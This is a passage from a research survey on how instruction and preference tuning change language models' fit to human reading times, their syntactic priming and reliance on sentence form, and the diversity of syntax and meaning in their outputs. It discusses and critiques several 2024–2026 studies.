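Among base models, those that predicted text better were worse at predicting reading times, perhaps because they predict words that people don't expect. The usual measure of text prediction is perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal, so lower is better. Most of the tuned models had higher perplexity than their base versions, so by this trend they should have predicted reading times better.

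The seven tuned models fell short of the trend in 32 of 34 tests. Tuned Llama 2 7B, for example, had a perplexity of 63.7 on Natural Stories and a predictive power of 7.07. OPT 2.7B, a base model from Meta, had a similar perplexity of 64.0 but a predictive power of 11.66. The 34 tests include two further measures, based on how uncertain a model is before it sees the next word. The tests reuse the same tuned models, so they are not fully independent, but the direction of the results is clear.

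Explicitly instructing the tuned models to predict the next word didn't change this result, so it wasn't simply caused by giving them bare sentence fragments. Other prompts made their probabilities more like human expectations, but small base models still did better.

### Why the reading results concern probabilities as well as syntax

A word can be surprising because of its grammar, its meaning or its rarity, and surprisal doesn't separate these causes. A model could keep all its grammatical knowledge and still match human reading less well because training has distorted its probabilities.

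Sharpening shows how. When it turns probabilities of 70% and 30% into 89% and 11%, as in the earlier example, the surprisal of the likelier word falls from 0.5 to 0.2 bits, while that of the other rises from 1.7 to 3.2. In general, if sharpening raises each probability to the power $k$, the new surprisal is

$$h'(w) = k\,h(w) + \log_2 \sum_v p(v)^k,$$

where the sum covers every possible next word $v$. A regression can absorb the factor $k$ by changing its coefficient. It can't absorb the second term in the same way, because that term varies from one context to the next.

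Calibration and reading-time prediction therefore partly measure the same thing. One could test how much they overlap by raising a tuned model's temperature until its next-word probabilities best fit ordinary text, then measuring again how well it predicts reading times. If this returned the model to the base-model trend, sharpening would explain the shortfall without any loss of syntactic knowledge. If it didn't, comparing sentences that are hard because of their structure with sentences that are hard because of odd word choices would help find the cause.

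### Reusing the other speaker's sentence structure

People in conversation tend to repeat each other's grammar. After hearing "I gave you the book", a person is more likely to say "you sent your mother the letter" than "you sent the letter to your mother". In *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, Eberstadt (2026) studied whether tuning changes this tendency in language models.

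The study used 707 short English conversations in which models had written one speaker's turns in place of the original person. It compared eight Llama and Gemma base models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, with their instruction-tuned versions. A parser broke each turn into grammatical rules, such as the rule that a sentence consists of a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. Eberstadt checked which rules from the preceding human turn reappeared in the reply.

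In all eight pairs, the tuned model's replies repeated more of these rules. Base models repeated between 14% and 17% of them, and tuned models between 19% and 26%. Overall, tuning made the odds that a rule would reappear 1.56 times as high.

Much of this increase had little to do with the preceding turn. The tuned models' replies contained more grammatical structure, so they were more likely to contain any given rule, and they also overlapped more with random turns from other conversations. When Eberstadt compared replies with the same number of different rules, tuning multiplied the odds of reusing a rule by 0.60, which would lower a 16% chance of reuse to about 10%.

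Tuning also made replies closer in meaning to the preceding turn in all eight pairs, as measured by a sentence-similarity model. Similarity in wording rose in four pairs and fell in the other four.

Less reuse of structure and more similarity in meaning is roughly what one would expect from Mueller and colleagues' conjecture. But reusing a structure differs from being sensitive to it. To correctly answer "Yes" to "Was the judge paid by the actor?", a model has to work out who paid whom, yet its answer repeats none of the question's structure. A model could also copy the question's grammar and still get the answer wrong.

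The lower figure for reuse also depends on comparing replies that are less typical of each model. Tuning makes replies richer in structure, so matching replies on richness tends to pair a base model's richer replies with a tuned model's plainer ones. Some of base models' richer replies may be richer because they echo the other speaker. Eberstadt repeated the analysis on replies of sizes common to both versions and got a similar odds ratio, 0.66, but this left out two thirds of the replies from tuned Gemma 3 27B.

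The result for meaning also has a simpler explanation. A model trained to answer what the user just said will stay closer to the topic, whatever happens to its handling of syntax. Eberstadt didn't compare similarity in meaning with a baseline from unrelated turns, and didn't separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning from those of preference training. The study is evidence that tuned models reply differently, but it doesn't show that human preferences caused the change or that the models understand sentence structure less well.

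### Relying too much on the form of a sentence

Tuning can also make models rely too much on sentence form. In Shaib and colleagues' experiment, the fine-tuned OLMo 2 model kept giving the expected answer when antonyms reversed a prompt's meaning, but often failed to when the sentence pattern changed. Form affected the model's answers more than meaning did, the reverse of what the conjecture predicts. Research from August 2026 found that a request's grammatical form also partly determines whether a chat model refuses it.

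Shaib and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, so their experiment doesn't test the effect of preference optimisation, but it suggests that the data can matter more than the objective. If the training examples link a topic to a sentence pattern, a model can lower its loss by learning that link. A reward model could in principle learn the same link from comparisons.

The finding is also compatible with poor structural generalisation. The patterns in their experiment were sequences of parts of speech, which a model can recognise without working out how the words fit together. A model that forms questions by moving the first auxiliary also relies on form, but on word order instead of structure. The same model could therefore be too sensitive to surface patterns and not sensitive enough to sentence structure.

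Sentences with the same pattern but different structures would help to distinguish sensitivity to structure from sensitivity to surface form. "The dog is eager to please" and "The dog is easy to please" have the same sequence of parts of speech, but the dog does the pleasing only in the first. If tuning made a model more likely to treat such sentences alike, and more sensitive to changes of pattern that preserve meaning, it would have shifted the model's sensitivity from structure to surface form.

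## Variety of sentence structure and of meaning in tuned models' output

Preference training can also narrow what a model writes. Its replies can become more alike in sentence structure, in meaning, or in both.

Whether tuning reduces variety more in sentence structure or in meaning bears on the first premise of Mueller and colleagues' conjecture, that people reward meaning much more than structure. At the penalised optimum, answers with equal scores keep their original odds relative to each other. A reward that depends only on meaning would therefore make the model favour certain meanings but leave the variety of phrasings for each one unchanged. If variety falls more in structure, the reward probably favours some sentence structures too, or training has missed the optimum.

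### How researchers measure variety

Most measures compare outputs in pairs. If $d(s_i,s_j)$ is the distance between two outputs, the diversity of $n$ outputs is the average distance over all pairs:

$$\mathrm{Div} = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{2}}\sum_{i<j} d(s_i,s_j).$$

*Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (Guo, Shang and Clavel, 2024) uses two such distances. For syntactic diversity, a parser turns each sentence into a tree labelled with parts of speech instead of words, and the distance depends on how many local patterns two trees share. "The actor paid the judge" and "The doctor thanked the lawyer" have the same tree, so the distance between them is zero. For semantic diversity, a sentence-similarity model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings.

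Meaning is easier to check in computer programs. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) ran programs on the same test inputs and treated two as equivalent if all their outputs matched. To measure structure, they parsed the code, gave the variables standard names and counted the different subtrees in the programs. They compared stories by asking GPT-4.1 mini how much two of them had in common.

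The names of these measures can be misleading. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, measure "syntactic diversity" by counting distinct runs of one to five words. By that count, the sentences about the actor and the doctor are very different, because they share only the word "the". Shypula and colleagues use nearly the same count to measure lexical diversity, or variety of wording.

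### Narrow output can be grammatical

Text can have high syntactic diversity without being grammatical. When Guo and colleagues tested checkpoints from OLMo's pretraining, syntactic diversity was highest at the start, when the model produced random tokens, and fell sharply as it began to learn.

Text can also lack diversity and still be grammatical. The same researchers compared sentence trees from stories by people and by six tuned models. Over 99% of each model's trees fell within the range of the human ones, but the models' ranges covered a smaller share of the human trees: 35% for Llama, 38% for Gemma, 39% for OLMo, 66% for Mistral, and 75% for Falcon and Qwen. The models wrote ordinary sentence structures but left out many that people use. Eberstadt found that tuned models' replies in conversation were rich in structure, but a structurally rich reply can still resemble the model's other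 replies.

A parser also assigns trees to ungrammatical sentences, so the 99% figure doesn't measure grammaticality. "The points system act as a guide" would get nearly the same tree as the correct version. Minimal pairs remain the better test of whether a model has learned subject-verb agreement.

This comparison included no base models, so the missing structures can't all be attributed to tuning. Guo and colleagues suggest that part of the gap comes from pretraining data. Less than 0.3% of OLMo's pretraining data came from Project Gutenberg books, one of its few sources of narrative prose.

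### One output per prompt or many

To find out when variety is lost, Guo and colleagues had OLMo continue story prompts after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning hardly changed any of their measures. DPO lowered syntactic diversity and raised lexical diversity. They then compared base and tuned versions in all six model families. The tuned versions used more varied wording but less varied sentence structures and meanings, and variety fell more in structure than in meaning.

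That ranking compares two scales with no common unit, so a fall of 0.05 in the distance between trees isn't equivalent to a fall of 0.05 in the distance between meanings. The design also makes a loss of structural variety easier to detect than a loss of variety in meaning, because each model wrote one story per prompt and the researchers compared stories from different prompts. A model that always used the same plot for a given prompt would still produce thousands of plots, because the prompts differ, but it could write them all in the same few sentence patterns.

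Their temperature test fits this explanation. Raising the temperature makes a model's output for any one prompt more varied, but it had no consistent effect on semantic diversity across prompts.

By contrast, Karouzos and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to summarise texts, sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 prompts, and compared only summaries from the same prompt. Semantic diversity was 0.46 after supervised fine-tuning on summaries of Reddit posts, 0.24 after DPO, and 0.32 after ORPO, a preference method that needs no reference model. Sharpening could cause such a loss without changing which summary is most likely. For example, if it turns a 70/30 split between two meanings into 89/11, the chance that two samples differ in meaning falls from 42% to 20%.

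In another set of runs, the preferred answers came from a larger "teacher" model. With the methods that learn from fixed data, semantic diversity fell to 0.07–0.08, while the measure of distinct word sequences fell from 0.86 to 0.51. In relative terms, diversity of meaning fell about twice as much as diversity of wording. This reverses the ranking in the story experiment, but it doesn't show that meaning narrowed more than syntax, because the study didn't measure sentence structure.

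Part of the loss of variety comes from the teacher model. About 10% of the summaries from a model trained on the teacher's answers followed one template, which opens with "The article discusses" and then covers what the author argues and what the article recommends. The teacher used this template at about the same rate, but only 0.2% of human summaries did. The model seems to have copied the template from the example answers, and supervised training could also teach it. PPO and GRPO, which train on the model's own answers, kept more semantic diversity (0.22 and 0.25) even when their reward model had learned from the teacher.

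Kirk and colleagues previously found that PPO made summaries less varied in both wording and meaning. Guo and colleagues found more varied wording after tuning and suggest that the results differ because the tasks differ. Another possible reason is that they compared outputs across prompts.

### Counting only output that works

Variety doesn't help the user if a model writes 32 programs that are each broken in a different way. Shypula and colleagues therefore count a program towards semantic diversity only if it runs without errors and returns a result on every test input.

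Suppose a supervised model and a preference-tuned model each write 32 programs. Of the supervised model's programs, 16 run, and these do 12 different things. Of the preference-tuned model's programs, 24 run, and these do 16 different things. Distinct programs that run make up a larger share of the preference-tuned model's total output, at 50% compared with 38%. But among only the programs that run, its share of distinct ones is smaller, at 67% compared with 75%.

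Real models showed this pattern. The researchers gave Llama and Tülu models 108 programming tasks that described a program's input but left its purpose open. The table shows the change from supervised to preference-tuned models as Cohen's $d$, the difference in averages divided by the spread of the scores. Positive numbers mean more variety after preference training.

| Models compared with supervised ones | Meaning, counting failures as useless | Structure, all programs that parse | Meaning, working programs only | Structure, working programs only |
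|---|---|---|---|---|
| All preference-tuned models | +0.77 | −1.30 | −1.31 | −0.32 |
| Models trained with reinforcement learning | +2.49 | −2.43 | −3.12 | −0.28 |

All the changes are statistically significant except the two in the last column. Without a filter on structure, preference training seems to reduce variety of structure and increase variety of meaning. Among working programs, it reduces variety of meaning and has little measurable effect on variety of structure. Much of the supervised models' extra structural variety apparently came from programs that failed.

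The same could happen with prose if a base model's unusual sentence trees came partly from broken sentences. Guo and colleagues checked by hand that their models wrote coherent text, but they didn't remove poor stories before measuring diversity. The analogy with code is loose, though, because choosing between a loop and a recursive function has little in common with choosing between the active and passive voice.

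Shypula and colleagues write that preference tuning increased both the lexical and syntactic diversity of stories. They report a measure of wording for the stories but none of syntax, so their results support only the lexical claim.

Their claim that useful semantic diversity also rose in stories needs qualifying. They multiplied the judged difference between two stories by the judged quality of each. For Tülu 3 8B, averaged over three prompt formats, DPO raised quality from 57 to 88 out of 100 but lowered the difference between stories from 59 to 32, and the combined score hardly moved, from 19.4 to 19.2. They report a clear rise after DPO in their statistical summary, but the average change in their raw scores is close to zero across the 12 comparisons of supervised and DPO versions. How much preference training helps therefore depends on how heavily the score weights quality.

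### When the reward checks only the answer

*BODHI* (Saha, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) measured changes in form and meaning in the same unit. It studied RLVR on mathematics, not preference training.

The researchers took partial solutions to competition problems and gave each model two possible continuations. In some pairs, both continuations took the same step in different words or notation, while in others they took different steps. They scored each continuation by its average log-probability per token, converted the two scores into probabilities, and calculated their entropy, which is highest when the two probabilities are equal.

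They compared four RLVR models with models trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions. RLVR lowered entropy between different steps in all four models, and significantly lowered entropy between different wordings in three. Entropy between steps fell more than entropy between wordings in three of the four models, and for Qwen3 8B the comparison wasn't significant ($p=0.11$).

Samples from two of the models confirmed the loss of variety in meaning. The researchers drew 128 continuations at each of 200 points in the solutions and grouped them by meaning. RLVR reduced the average number of different next steps by about 2 for Qwen3 8B and 8 for Gemma 3 12B.

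A reward for correct answers should have this effect, because the choice of method affects how often the answer is right, while wording usually does not. Reward models trained on human preferences also respond to style, which could be why structure narrowed more in the story experiment. But the tasks and measures also differ, so the contrast is only suggestive.

A simpler explanation is that, before tuning, the probabilities of two different steps are usually more uneven than those of two wordings. Squaring both probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 turns 55/45 into only about 60/40, but 70/30 into about 84/16. Entropy would therefore fall more for steps even if training sharpened both kinds of choice equally.

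The lost variety included useful alternatives. In a separate test, Saha and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B to solve mazes. The RLVR version solved 13% of them and the imitation-trained version 8%. When the program blocked illegal moves, the RLVR version solved 39% and the imitation-trained version 63%. The RLVR version had made fewer illegal moves, but it explored fewer of the legal routes.

### Comparing two generations of models

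In these studies, a difference in diversity between two unrelated models does not show that tuning caused a change. For example, Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, asked older base models (LLaMA, Falcon and Mistral) and newer tuned ones (Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.3, Mistral 7B v0.3 and GPT-4o) to write opening paragraphs for *New York Times* articles.

They parsed the results with the English Resource Grammar, a set of rules written by linguists, and counted how often each grammatical construction occurred. If $p_i$ is the share of construction $i$, the Shannon index of diversity is

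$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i.$$

Ten equally common constructions give an index of 2.3. If one construction accounts for 91% of cases and the other nine for 1% each, the index falls to 0.5.

People used the most varied mix of constructions, followed by the older models and then the newer ones. The drop in variety from older to newer models was even larger for word types. These types classify words by their grammatical behaviour, such as verbs that take a clause, so this "lexical" result is also partly about syntax. Human news writing barely changed between 2023 and 2025, so a general change in journalistic style doesn't explain the models' shift.

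But instruction tuning was only one of several differences between the two groups. The older models had 7 to 65 billion parameters, while the newer ones included two with at least 70 billion and GPT-4o, whose size OpenAI hasn't disclosed. The newer models also had different training data. They received detailed instructions to write a paragraph of two or three sentences, whereas the older ones continued a text. Average sentence length rose from 18–20 tokens to 22–29, which by itself changes the mix of constructions.

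Gude and colleagues attribute much of the syntactic narrowing to the newer models' avoidance of names, dates and measurements. Leaving out names also removes the noun phrases that contain them, so a change in content can look like a change in syntax. The newer text was also easier to parse, which gives no sign that the models' grammar had got worse.

Qwen 2.5 has public base versions. Giving them the same headlines, with a few example paragraphs to set the length and format, would show how much of the difference remains between models of the same generation.
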